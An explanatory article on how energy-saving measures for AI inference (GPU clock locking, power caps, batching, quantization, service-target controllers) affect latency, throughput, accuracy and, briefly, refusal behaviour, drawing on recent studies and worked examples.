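# How Optimising AI Systems for Energy Affects Latency, Robustness and Safety

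## What is measured, and how one setting moves several measures

Lowering the clock speed of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, reduces the power the chip draws. It also slows the chip's arithmetic, so a user may wait longer for each answer. This is an example of a coupling, where a change that an operator makes to improve one measure also shifts another. Couplings matter in any AI system in use because the operator has to keep several things acceptable at once, including the electricity bill, the response time and the model's behaviour when someone asks it for help with a crime.

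An interaction effect occurs when two changes made together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose answers take 1.0 second at the start, a lower clock speed alone raises this to 1.2 seconds, and processing more requests at once alone raises it to 1.3 seconds. If the two delays simply added up, both changes together would give 1.5 seconds. A measured time of 1.9 seconds would mean an interaction effect of 0.4 seconds, which testing each change separately could not have shown. All such comparisons need a baseline, which is the reference configuration that a changed configuration is compared with. A configuration includes everything that determines how a model runs in service: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), their numerical precision, the hardware, the clock speed, the number of requests processed together, the reasoning effort, the prompts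 and the safety checks.

Operators try to save energy because serving models takes a lot of electricity, which costs money and is often in short supply. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the electricity consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 terawatt-hours for 2030 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, 2026).

### The measures and their units

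Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, in joules or watt-hours (one watt-hour is 3,600 joules), and it equals average power multiplied by time. A GPU that draws 300 watts for 10 seconds uses 3,000 joules. If a lower clock cuts the draw to 240 watts but stretches the job to 12.5 seconds, the GPU still uses 3,000 joules, so the user waits longer and no energy is saved. On phones, a lower clock can even increase energy use. *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance* (2025) found that the software that sets phones' clock speeds ran the GPU too slowly while a language model was generating its answer, which delayed the answer and raised the energy used per word. Power still matters separately from energy, because a data centre's supply and cooling limit how many watts it can draw.

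Configurations are usually compared by energy per token, typically in millijoules or joules. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. Energy per completed task can rank configurations differently. For example, a configuration that uses 1,000 joules per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time uses about 1,110 joules per success, while one that uses 900 joules per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time uses 1,200. Energy per token also doesn't reflect how many tokens are used. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but that newer uses such as reasoning, video generation and agents that carry out long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

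Latency is the time from a request to its response, in seconds or milliseconds. For language models, engineers often split it into time to first token and time between tokens, because readers will tolerate a long answer if the text appears steadily. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) notes that reasoning models produce many "thought" tokens before the first one the user can see, so users wait longer for visible text even when each token is generated quickly.

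Mean latency can hide very slow requests. If 95 requests take one second each and five take twenty, the mean is just under two seconds, a delay that no user experienced. Tail latency measures the slowest requests, for example with the p99, the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. Here the p99 is twenty seconds. Queues are a common cause of high tail latency. In *GreenLLM*, Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025) replayed recorded chat traffic and found that a long prompt at the head of a shared queue held up the short ones behind it. Sending long and short prompts to separate GPUs raised the share of requests that met the service target (the latency an operator commits to) from 89.9% to 96.4%.

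Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, such as tokens or requests per second, and it affects the operator's costs. It is not the inverse of latency, which is how long a user waits, because a system can process many inputs at once. *Metrics and evaluations for computational and sustainable AI efficiency* (Liu, Liu and Hu, 2025) reports a test in which a GPU classified 100 images together in 12.6 milliseconds. That is about 7,900 images a second, but each image still took the full 12.6 milliseconds.

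The remaining measures describe the model's behaviour. Correctness (or accuracy) is the share of test tasks that it gets right. Robustness is how well its behaviour holds up when inputs, hardware or conditions differ from the normal ones, including when an attacker chooses the inputs. It has no unit of its own, so evaluators usually state it as a loss, such as a drop of ten percentage points in accuracy between clean questions and misspelt ones. Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so the rate is of little use unless the evaluator also counts how often the model declines harmless requests. It also does not measure safety as a whole, because a system can do damage while carrying out a harmless request.

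Few studies measure all of this together. Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, reviewed 123 studies of energy saving and found that researchers evaluate the relation between energy, latency and accuracy inconsistently. They had to add a rule to exclude papers that claimed efficiency gains without measuring energy, after finding several during screening. Such papers rely on a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity used in place of the one that matters. None of the review's research questions mentions safety. On AI agents, Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% reported capability measures and only 30% considered human-centred or economic ones.

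### How a language model serves a request

A GPU stores a language model's weights in memory next to its arithmetic units and must fetch them whenever it computes. It processes each request in two phases.

In the first phase, prefill, the GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. It stores intermediate results for each token, known as keys and values, in the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them for later tokens. In the second phase, decode, the GPU generates the answer one token at a time. At each step it reads the weights and the KV cache, computes the next token and adds that token's keys and values to the cache. Prefill, plus any time in a queue, largely determines the time to first token, while decode determines the time between tokens.

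Decode is usually limited by how fast the GPU can read memory, and prefill by how fast it can do arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) tested models of about four billion weights on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU that can read at most 4.8 terabytes a second from memory and perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At two bytes each, the weights fill about 8 gigabytes, so reading them once takes about 1.7 milliseconds. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 8 billion operations, which the H200 can do in less than a hundredth of a millisecond. For a single user, the arithmetic units therefore spend nearly all of decode waiting for data, so decode is called memory-bound. In prefill, the GPU can use each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, reading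 the weights still takes 1.7 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes about 8, so prefill is compute-bound.

Engineers express the same reasoning in the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to both phases:

achievable operations per second = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and *I* is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it fetches. On the H200, the arithmetic and bandwidth limits meet at about 206 operations per byte, while decoding for one user performs about one operation per byte.

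*SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, however, found in its modelling that prefill becomes more sensitive to memory speed when prompts are very short, around 64 tokens, or very long. Decode is also limited by more than memory. The textbook estimate of the time for one decode step is the size of the weights and the cache divided by the memory bandwidth. According to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), this estimate overstates the speed-up that a single user gets from a fast GPU by a factor of three. The H200 measurements show where part of the extra time goes. In the software mode that Ma and colleagues used, the GPU stood idle between small programs while the host computer launched the next one, and at the default clock it was busy less than half the time.

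Batching uses the idle arithmetic capacity by processing several requests together, so that the GPU reads the weights once to produce a token for each of them. For answers of about 1,000 tokens, going from one request to 32 cut the energy per output token more than twentyfold on the H200, a larger effect than any clock setting had in the same experiments. But batching adds delay, since a request may have to wait for a batch to fill and a larger batch takes longer to process. Each request also needs its own KV cache, and with long prompts the caches can take up as much memory as the weights or more.

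Lowering the clock slows prefill roughly in proportion, and Liu, Zapater and colleagues model it that way, so that halving the clock doubles the prefill time. Decode slows much less. Running the H200 at 780 megahertz instead of 1,980 reduced decode throughput by about 1% in most of the tests with 1,000-token answers. If an operator lowers the clock moderately, users may therefore notice a later first token and little else.

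*Energy-Efficient LLM Serving via Disaggregated Attention–FFN and Flexible Frequency Scaling* (2026) reports a stronger effect of clock speed on decode time. Raising the clock from 210 to 1,410 megahertz shortened decode by 33% in the attention part of the model, which reads the KV cache, and by 72% in the feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The two findings are compatible because this second experiment started from a far lower clock and processed 64 requests at a time, and either condition leaves less spare computing capacity. The H200 data also show an interaction between clock speed and batch size. For a model built mostly on Mamba2 layers, an alternative to attention, a clock of 390 megahertz kept the loss of decode throughput under 5% with one request at a time, but staying within that limit with 32 requests required 1,185 megahertz. Testing the low clock only on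 single requests and the large batch only at full speed would have missed the slowdown from combining them.

Operators can also shrink the model. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. With 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, for instance, the GPU fetches a quarter as many bytes of weights. Pruning means deleting weights, or whole parts of the network, that seem to contribute little.

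### How measures become coupled

In the simplest couplings, two measures depend on the same limited resource, whether time, memory or power. For example, *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), a hardware design study, shows that a larger batch makes better use of the arithmetic units but needs more memory, because each added request brings a KV cache. Once the memory is full, the next request has to wait, so a setting chosen to save energy increases tail latency. The model still performs the calculation its developers intended, and an operator can weaken the coupling by buying more memory.

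More memory does not help when the change alters the model's computation. Quantization rounds the model's weights to save memory, so the operator is in effect running a slightly different model. If the available values lie 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15, and billions of other weights are rounded in the same way. Most answers stay the same because one continuation was much more probable than the alternatives. Where the probabilities were close, rounding can change which continuation is chosen, and this may include the choice between refusing a harmful request and complying with it.

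Saving energy can also remove work that another property depends on. Ma and Patterson describe reasoning as a step that improves the quality of answers but greatly increases the time needed to produce them. An operator who caps the number of reasoning tokens saves time and energy but loses whatever those tokens contributed, such as a check that would have caught an arithmetic error. Similarly, switching off a filter that screens prompts for harmful requests saves energy but removes a safeguard. Neither change alters the model's weights, so testing the model on its own, with its full reasoning or without the filter, would not reveal the loss.

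Contention for a resource shows up in measures that most operators already monitor, such as latency and memory use. An altered computation or a missing step can improve all of those measures, and only testing the answers will reveal any loss of quality. A single change can also have more than one effect. Quantizing the weights alters the computation but also frees memory. If the operator fills that memory with a larger batch, the resulting delay comes from the batch, and an evaluator who attributes it to the rounding will correct the wrong setting.

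## How clock speed, power limits and batching trade energy for delay

A working GPU draws some power whatever its clock speed, and more power the faster its transistors switch. Engineers estimate the switching part as proportional to *V*²*f*, where *V* is the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. A faster clock also needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, the switching part grows with the cube of the frequency. Liu and colleagues use this approximation for the A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. Total power is then

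*P*(*f*) = *P*₀ + *c* · *f*³

where *P*₀ is the static power, which does not depend on the clock, and *c* is a constant for the chip and the program it runs.

When arithmetic limits the speed of a job, as it does in most prefill, the job takes *W*/*f* seconds, where *W* is the number of clock cycles it needs. Multiplying power by time gives the energy:

*E*(*f*) = *W* (*P*₀/*f* + *c* · *f*²)

Raising the clock speed shrinks the first term, because the chip draws static power for a shorter time, but increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the clock speed that uses the least energy, *f* = (*P*₀/2*c*)^(1/3).

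Suppose the static power is 100 watts, *c* is 50 watts per cubic gigahertz and the job needs 2 billion cycles. The lowest-energy clock is then 1 gigahertz.

| Clock | Time | Power while working | Energy for the job | Energy over 4 seconds, idling at 60 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GHz | 1 s | 500 W | 500 J | 680 J |
| 1 GHz | 2 s | 150 W | 300 J | 420 J |
| 0.5 GHz | 4 s | 106.25 W | 425 J | 425 J |

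Lowering the clock speed from 2 gigahertz to 1 saves 200 joules and adds one second. Lowering it again to 0.5 gigahertz adds two more seconds and uses 125 joules more than running at 1 gigahertz, because the chip draws static power for four seconds instead of two and there was little switching energy left to save.

The formula leaves out the power that a GPU draws while it waits for requests. Liu and colleagues include it by counting energy over a fixed period and adding idle power for the time left after the work is done. The last column of the table does the same, with an assumed idle draw of 60 watts. Since the GPU would draw those 60 watts anyway, only the other 40 watts of static power depend on how long the job takes, and the best clock speed falls from 1 gigahertz to about 0.74. If idling used much less power, finishing quickly would save more energy. *KAIROS* (Yuan, Chowdhury and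 Talati, 2026), a study of power control for AI agents, puts the idle draw of Nvidia's H100 at about 50 watts. Even a little work at the lowest clock speed can add another 100 watts.

Liu and colleagues measured the same U-shaped curve on the A100, which runs at up to 1.41 gigahertz. Prefill used the least energy at about 0.95 to 1.05 gigahertz, and decode used the least at an even lower clock speed.

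### Waiting in a queue

In service, requests arrive at irregular times, and a GPU with a lower clock finishes fewer of them per second. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which has one server, random arrivals averaging λ per second and random service times averaging 1/μ seconds. As long as μ is larger than λ, the mean response time, including the wait, is

1/(μ − λ)

Suppose jobs like the one in the table arrive at an average of 0.4 a second. At 2 gigahertz they take one second each on average, so μ is 1 and the mean response time is 1/0.6, or 1.67 seconds. At 1 gigahertz μ is 0.5 and the mean response time is 1/0.1, or 10 seconds. Slowing the clock to 1 gigahertz, the speed that uses the least energy per job, therefore doubles the processing time but makes the response time six times as long. At 0.5 gigahertz the GPU could finish only 0.25 jobs a second, fewer than arrive, and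 the queue would grow without limit.

Lowering the clock speed adds the most seconds to the slowest requests. Random arrivals come in clusters, and the GPU can clear the resulting backlog only with capacity it does not need for new arrivals. At 2 gigahertz this spare capacity is 0.6 jobs a second, so a backlog of five jobs clears in about 8 seconds. At 1 gigahertz it is 0.1 jobs a second, so the same backlog takes about 50 seconds to clear, and another cluster may well arrive before then. If the server takes requests in order, the p99 in this model is about 4.6 times the mean, so it rises from 7.7 seconds at 2 gigahertz to 46 seconds at 1 gigahertz.

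A request that arrives when the GPU is free takes only one second longer at the lower clock than at the higher one. But only 20% of requests arrive when the GPU is free at the lower clock, compared with 60% at the higher clock. An evaluator who sent one request at a time would measure the extra second but not the increase in time spent waiting for the GPU.

### When slower agents fill the memory

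Unfinished jobs also occupy memory, which can turn an energy saving into a loss. Yuan and colleagues studied programming agents, which call a language model many times and run commands or tests between calls. An agent's KV cache grows with every turn until the agent finishes. They served a coding model with 30 billion parameters on a single H100. New tasks, each a real software bug to fix, arrived at random at an average of 0.08 per second, and about 17 agents were in progress at a time. The agents took 37 turns on average, and the longest took 2,518.

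Lowering the maximum clock speed from 1,680 to 900 megahertz cut energy use by about 30%, with little effect on throughput or latency. Below 900 megahertz, both energy use and latency rose sharply.

The reversal starts because agents keep arriving at the same rate while each takes longer to finish, so more are in progress at once. In a stable system, the average number in progress equals the arrival rate times the average time each agent stays. With 17 agents in progress and 0.08 arriving per second, the average stay is about 210 seconds. If a lower clock speed increased this to 300 seconds, an average of 24 agents would be holding KV caches in memory.

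Once the caches no longer fit in memory, the server evicts some of them. When an evicted agent makes its next call, the GPU has to process the agent's earlier text again, which takes extra time and energy. This also slows the other agents, so their caches stay in memory longer, and even a short overload can leave the server stuck in a cycle of eviction and reprocessing. In the experiment, memory use stayed stable at 1,185 megahertz, but at 660 megahertz it grew until it exceeded the GPU's capacity.

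In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues replayed one short task repeatedly to measure the effect of running out of memory. The caches fitted in memory at 0.5 requests a second but not at 0.6. This 20% increase in load cut the rate at which agents completed their work by 44% and tripled the time they spent in model calls. Moving the evicted caches to the host computer's memory, instead of recomputing them, only reduced the drop in completion rate to 42%.

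The turning point of 900 megahertz applies to this model, this GPU and this arrival rate. With fewer arrivals, the operator could presumably lower the clock speed further, and with more, memory could run out at a clock speed that was safe at this rate. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal the turning point, because a single agent rarely fills the memory. Lowering numerical precision, like lowering the clock speed, sometimes increases energy use.

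### Power caps and clock locks during decode

The rule that a job takes *W*/*f* seconds fails when memory limits its speed, as it usually does in decode. A lower clock then barely lengthens the job, so energy falls by nearly the same proportion as power.

An operator can lower a GPU's clock speed directly, by locking it at a chosen value, or indirectly, by setting a power cap in watts. With a cap, the GPU's driver lowers the clock only when the power draw would otherwise exceed the cap. Data centres use caps because they guarantee a maximum draw, which lets an operator install more GPUs than the power supply could support if all of them ran at full power.

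Ma and colleagues compared the two methods on the H200, which has a rated power of 700 watts. They tested caps of 280, 420, 500, 600 and 700 watts on decode for a single user, with answers of about 1,000 tokens. Throughput varied by less than 2% between the caps, because the GPU never drew more than about 215 watts, below even the lowest cap. An operator who set a 280-watt cap would see the GPU staying under it and might credit the cap with a saving, although the GPU would have drawn the same power without it.

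Locking the clock at the best speed saved between 20% and 32% of decode energy for answers of up to about 4,000 tokens, depending on the model and batch size, with little loss of throughput. For models with conventional attention and 1,000-token answers, the saving was about a quarter. The cube rule predicts much larger savings, but cutting the clock to a fifth of its top speed reduced total power by only about a third, because much of the H200's power draw does not depend on clock speed. Raising the clock from 1,590 to 1,980 megahertz, the top of its range, added about 9% to the power draw and almost nothing to decode throughput.

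The cap began to reduce throughput when the GPU served a large batch with long answers. Each decode step then processes a growing KV cache for every request, which keeps the GPU busier and raises its power draw. Models with conventional attention came close to the full 700 watts, and the 280-watt cap cut their throughput by up to 44%. With a 44% cut, an answer takes about 1.8 times as long. Gated DeltaNet, which replaces most of the attention layers with a fixed-size memory, kept its throughput under the same cap.

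A power cap slows the answer only if the draw would exceed the cap and the speed of the work depends on the clock. Short answers for a single user meet neither condition, so the cap doesn't affect their latency. Long answers in large batches meet both for the attention models, so the cap strongly affects latency. The suitable speed for a locked clock also depends on the workload. With answers of 16,000 tokens and at least 16 concurrent requests, the attention models needed 1,590 megahertz to keep the loss of throughput within 5%, and the saving shrank to less than 10%. An operator who chose 780 megahertz after testing short answers would slow the long ones considerably.

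Power caps have a more visible effect on GPUs whose power draw comes closer to the cap. Ifath and Haque (2026), in *Characterizing Performance-Energy Trade-offs of Large Language Models in Multi-Request Workflows*, tested caps between 150 and 250 watts on an A100 whose default limit was 250. For a search assistant with eight simultaneous users, the 150-watt cap noticeably increased latency, while raising the cap above about 200 watts didn't improve speed further. When the same GPU summarised long documents piece by piece, lowering the cap from 250 to 150 watts cut energy use by 12.6% with vLLM, a widely used serving program, but slowed the summaries. That GPU was busy about 90% of the time in the heaviest summarising test, whereas the H200 was busy less than half the time on 1,000-token answers, so the two studies are consistent.

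The size of the saving from clock locking is less certain. Some of the slack on the H200 came from gaps between small programs, and Ma and colleagues point out that software which removes these gaps would raise the power draw and change the response to clock speed. Adjusting the clock has also saved energy with other software, however. Liu and colleagues tried it with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM on A100s, running a 14-billion-weight model on traffic recorded at Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Decoding used 27% to 38% less energy than under Nvidia's default control, which kept the clock high even when demand was low.

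### Batching

On the H200, locking the clock cut decode energy by at most about a third, while batching cut it by a factor of more than 20. The delay that batching causes depends partly on whether the server waits for a batch to fill.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Camel*, model a server that does wait. Processing a batch of *b* requests involves a fixed amount of work *C*₀ plus an amount *C*₁ for each request. Leaving out a fitting constant, the processing time and the energy per request are

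*t* = (*C*₀ + *b* · *C*₁)/*f*

*E* per request = *P*(*f*) · (*C*₀/*b* + *C*₁)/*f*

If requests arrive at an even rate of λ per second, each one waits on average (*b* − 1)/(2λ) seconds for a batch of *b* requests to fill. At one request a second, the average wait is 1.5 seconds for a batch of 4 and 9.5 seconds for a batch of 20, in which the first request waits 19 seconds. Each doubling of the batch size saves less additional energy but adds a longer wait. Going from one request to two removes half of the fixed work per request, while going from 16 to 32 removes only another 1/32 of the original amount and adds eight seconds to the average wait.

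Larger batches can also shorten delays, because they let the server handle more requests per second. If each batch takes 0.9 seconds of fixed work plus 0.1 seconds per request, a server that handles requests singly finishes one a second. When two arrive every second, its queue grows without limit. With batches of eight, the server finishes eight requests in 1.7 seconds. Each request waits 1.75 seconds on average for its batch to fill, so the average response time is about 3.5 seconds. The formula for the wait leaves out the time a full batch spends waiting for the one before it, so it understates the delay when batches are too small for the load.

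Xu and colleagues tested 49 combinations of clock speed and batch size on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices, running a one-billion-weight model that received one request a second. They scored each combination on energy and latency, weighted equally and each measured relative to its value at the highest clock speed and largest batch. The best combination was 816 megahertz (from a range of 306 to 931) with batches of 20 (from a range of 4 to 28). Its average wait was 9.5 seconds, which few people using a chatbot would accept, but it scored well because the wait with batches of 28 averaged 13.5 seconds. Giving more weight to latency could change the result, and the operator has to judge how many joules a second of someone's time is worth, since it can't be measured.

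Servers such as vLLM avoid the wait by adding new requests to a batch already in progress, but sharing the batch makes each decode step slower. In the earlier example, the H200 reads 8 gigabytes of weights per step. If each request has a KV cache of 0.5 gigabytes, reading the weights and one cache takes about 1.8 milliseconds. With 32 requests, the GPU reads 24 gigabytes in 5 milliseconds and produces 32 tokens per step. Total throughput is about 11 times higher, but each user receives tokens at roughly a third of the earlier speed. Longer caches also reduce the energy saving, because the GPU reads the weights once for the whole batch but reads a separate cache for each request.

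Whether batching saves energy depends on the workload. Ifath and Haque ran a model with seven billion weights on vLLM and varied the maximum number of requests the server could process together. For a search assistant, raising this limit cut energy per token by a factor of up to 2.6, and in a test with eight users it also cut latency. All the assistant's requests began with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions, so the server could reuse the cached results. When the model summarised documents in a chain, with each summary feeding into the next, energy per token rose with batch size. A group of agents writing software together used the least energy per token with no batching.

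They attribute the increases to queueing delays, fragmented caches and the mixing of very different requests. Their measurements show that the summarising requests reused little cached text, which explains why batching helped less there. The rise in energy per token is harder to explain, because the GPU still reads the weights once for several requests. In their more detailed summarising tests, larger batches made the work faster but raised total energy, so power must have risen by a larger factor than time fell. Whatever the cause, an operator who runs chained tasks cannot assume the twentyfold saving that Ma and colleagues measured on independent requests.

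Even a lightly loaded H100 draws far more power than an idle one, so four half-busy GPUs can use more than two busy ones. On four H100s serving agents, Yuan and colleagues cut the average draw from 1,280 watts to 785 by adjusting the clocks while sharing the agents out evenly. Filling some GPUs before using the others brought it down to 687 watts. In this test, the slowest agents also ran slightly faster than with even sharing, at 26.9 tokens a second instead of 25.4.

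### Controllers that work to a service target

The best clock speed changes with the load, so several research groups have built controllers that adjust it continuously. These controllers use slack, the difference between the latency an operator has promised and the latency the system achieves at full speed. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a request whose first token appears after 75 milliseconds when the target is 400, so the GPU could run more slowly and still meet the target.

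The GreenLLM controller handles prefill and decode on separate GPUs. For prefill, it estimates the processing time of each waiting prompt from the prompt's length, then picks the lowest-energy clock speed that would clear the queue before the deadline. For decode, it aims to keep 95% of the gaps between tokens to 100 milliseconds or less. A table prepared in advance gives a range of clock speeds for the current rate of output, and the controller adjusts the clock within that range by checking the gaps every 20 milliseconds. It raises the clock by 15 megahertz if the 95th percentile is over 100 milliseconds, lowers it by the same amount if the percentile is under 65, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

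Yuan and colleagues' controller, KAIROS, bases its decisions mainly on GPU memory use. It raises the clock speed as the agents' caches fill the memory, reaching full speed at 75% of capacity, and holds back new agents when memory is nearly full. If any agent generates tokens more slowly than its target rate, KAIROS switches to the highest clock speed. Across the main tests, it reduced average power by 27% while meeting a target of 20 tokens per second for all but the slowest 5% of agents. A fixed clock speed of 810 megahertz saved slightly more power but missed the target far more often.

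Holding back new agents was essential. Yuan and colleagues ran a test with 0.05 new tasks a second in which they switched off only the part of the controller that does this. The lower clock speed then let the caches overflow, and the server could no longer keep up with new tasks. The speed that at least 95% of agents reached fell to 2.3 tokens a second.

The savings shrink as the slack disappears:

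| Controller and test | With most slack | With least slack |
|---|---|---|
| GreenLLM, chat traffic (Liu and colleagues) | 27.5% less energy at 1 request a second | 6.8% less at 10 requests a second |
| KAIROS, data-analysis agents (Yuan and colleagues) | 32.9% less power at a target of 20 tokens a second | 6.3% less at a target of 45 |
| KAIROS, the coding agent Claude Code (Yuan and colleagues) | 36.7% less power at 0.001 tasks a second | 9.0% less at 0.005 |

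A saving measured on a quiet system therefore does little to predict the saving on a busy one. The measured saving also depends on whether the test enforced a latency target. When Liu and colleagues replayed chat traffic at five requests a second with the clock fixed at 0.75 gigahertz, energy use fell by about 47%. With the controller enforcing its latency targets, it fell by 18% at the same request rate.

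Users may still notice slower output when a system meets its service target. In Liu and colleagues' test of decode at light load, the 90th-percentile gap between tokens grew from 40–46 milliseconds to 60–66. This was within the target, so the slowdown would not appear in a count of targets met. Some requests also missed their targets. Liu and colleagues put the increase in violations at less than 3.5%, but their detailed results include larger increases. For a 30-billion-weight model on one of the Azure traces, the share of requests that met the target for gaps between tokens fell from 99.8% to 93.8%, while energy use fell by 22.5%.

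Liu and colleagues report energy and latency, but not the correctness of the answers or how the model handles harmful requests. This omission is reasonable when only the clock speed changes, because a slower GPU performs the same calculations. Yuan and colleagues make the same argument and check only for tasks that time out. With no speed target, the controller caused one extra timeout in 861 tasks at the higher of two arrival rates. With a target of 25 tokens a second, it caused none.

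Yuan and colleagues' main tests could not have revealed a change in the answers, because they replayed recordings of real agent runs with the same number of tokens at each step. This gives every configuration identical work and makes the energy comparison fair, but it also fixes in advance how many turns each agent takes. The speed target is a proxy metric, since an agent can produce tokens quickly and still take a long time to finish its task. Besides the clock speed, both controllers change which requests the GPU processes together, by slowing requests down, holding agents back or moving them between GPUs, and batch size can change a model's output.

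## When a cheaper configuration uses more energy or time

Engineers often compare configurations by the number of parameters (weights), the number of arithmetic operations, the bits per number or the running time. These proxy metrics are easier to obtain than energy figures, but running time leaves out power draw, and the other three leave out both power and time.

### Parameters and arithmetic operations

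*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that parameter count can be a misleading proxy for speed. It compared versions of the Vision Transformer, an image classifier that cuts a picture into square patches and processes each patch as a token. The version with 8-pixel patches has 86.5 million parameters, performs 78.5 billion operations per image and takes 7.17 milliseconds. The version with 64-pixel patches has 95.3 million parameters but performs only 0.93 billion operations and takes 0.11 milliseconds. The 8-pixel version is 65 times slower, despite having fewer parameters, because it processes 785 tokens per image instead of 17.

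Operation counts can also be a poor guide to speed. EfficientNet models, designed to use few operations, were among the most accurate for a given operation count. But on an Nvidia V100 GPU, Swin Transformers classified more images per second at similar accuracy. The count doesn't measure how many operations can run at once or how long the chip waits for data.

Dos Santos Ferreira, Lawrence and Paleyes (2026), in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to energy by running 200 designs for a small image classifier on a machine with an A100 GPU. The correlation with energy use was −0.12 for parameters, 0.26 for operations and 0.79 for running time, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. Some designs included pooling layers, which shrink the image and so reduce the work without changing the number of parameters. The smaller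 designs probably also left much of the GPU idle, so cutting their operations saved little energy. Parameter count is a better guide when the models resemble each other. Across four language models with 132 million to 8 billion parameters, energy per token rose fairly predictably with size.

Operation counts also leave out memory traffic, which matters most in decode. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on a recent Nvidia GPU in which reading one byte from memory used about 93 picojoules and one 16-bit operation used about 0.5. At those rates, each decode step of the four-billion-weight model in the earlier example uses about 0.74 joules to read 8 gigabytes of weights and about 0.004 joules to perform 8 billion operations. Halving the operations without reducing the bytes read would therefore save almost no energy.

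Idle time can change which of two models uses less energy. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion per token, so it should need less energy than Qwen3-8B, which uses all of its 8 billion. Ma and colleagues measured both on an H100 with one request at a time. When the host computer launched each small GPU program separately, Qwen3-Coder-30B used 5.32 joules per token and Qwen3-8B used 3.79. When the software recorded the sequence of programs once and replayed it, a technique called CUDA graphs, Qwen3-Coder-30B used 1.60 joules per token and Qwen3-8B used 3.10, with the same parameters and operations as before. The mixture-of-experts model runs many more small programs, so removing the idle gaps between them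 saved it more energy.

Powerful hardware wastes energy when it has too little work to do. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues generated text with Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, one request at a time. A server with an Nvidia L4 GPU produced about 23 tokens a second at 14.3 joules per token, while a laptop without a separate GPU produced 2.5 tokens a second at about 8 joules per token. The laptop's advantage depends partly on an assumption in the measuring software, which attributed 192 watts to the server's 512 gigabytes of main memory, far more memory than this model needs. The advantage also disappeared when the server processed requests in batches of 831, which reduced its energy use to 0.37 joules per token.

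### Fewer bits per number

Quantization reduces the bytes that a GPU has to fetch, but it only saves time or energy on the arithmetic if the chip can calculate directly in the smaller format and the software uses that ability. In *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, a review by engineers at Dell, Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026) explain that on a chip without 4-bit arithmetic, the software silently converts the numbers back to 16 bits before each calculation, so quantization saves only memory. The conversion also takes time. They cite research that puts this overhead at 20% to 90% for existing 4-bit methods on GPUs.

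*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Vector Institute in Toronto, measured how lower precision affects energy use and tested whether efficiency measures change a benchmark's conclusions. It covered three models that handle both text and images: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. The models answered 2,000 text questions from BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and 1,998 questions about images from a related benchmark, BBQ-V.

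The baseline used 16-bit numbers and processed one question at a time. The six other conditions used larger batches, 8-bit integers (INT8), 4-bit weights, fewer questions, half the questions with larger batches, and half the questions with INT8. All runs used one A100. El Kady and colleagues measured energy with the GPU's built-in counter, starting after the model had loaded and stopping after the last batch.

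INT8 kept accuracy within 0.75 percentage points of the 16-bit baseline, but it used between 1.79 and 4.26 times as much energy. It used more than twice as much in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the worst INT8 result and a result for larger batches. Average power is the measured energy divided by the time.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Time | Average power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
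| BBQ, baseline | 53.2 min | 204 W | 0.181 kWh |
| BBQ, INT8 | 436.5 min | 106 W | 0.771 kWh |
| BBQ-V, baseline | 72.7 min | 229 W | 0.278 kWh |
| BBQ-V, larger batches | 55.9 min | 343 W | 0.320 kWh |

With INT8 the GPU drew about half as much power but took 8.2 times as long. The software probably caused the slowdown, since the A100 can multiply 8-bit integers directly. El Kady and colleagues used LLM.int8(), a method in the bitsandbytes library that splits each large multiplication in two. It handles unusually large values in 16 bits, rounds the rest to 8 bits, multiplies them, converts the result back and adds the two parts. El Kady and colleagues did not measure how long each step took, but the low power suggests that the GPU was idle between small steps for much of the run.

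One 4-bit method stored the weights in 4 bits but did the arithmetic in 16 bits, so the GPU had to convert the weights each time it used them. Energy use ranged from 17% below the baseline to about 14% above it, and accuracy fell by 2.4 to 7.05 points in five of the six combinations. Rounding the weights can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, which measuring energy and accuracy would not show.

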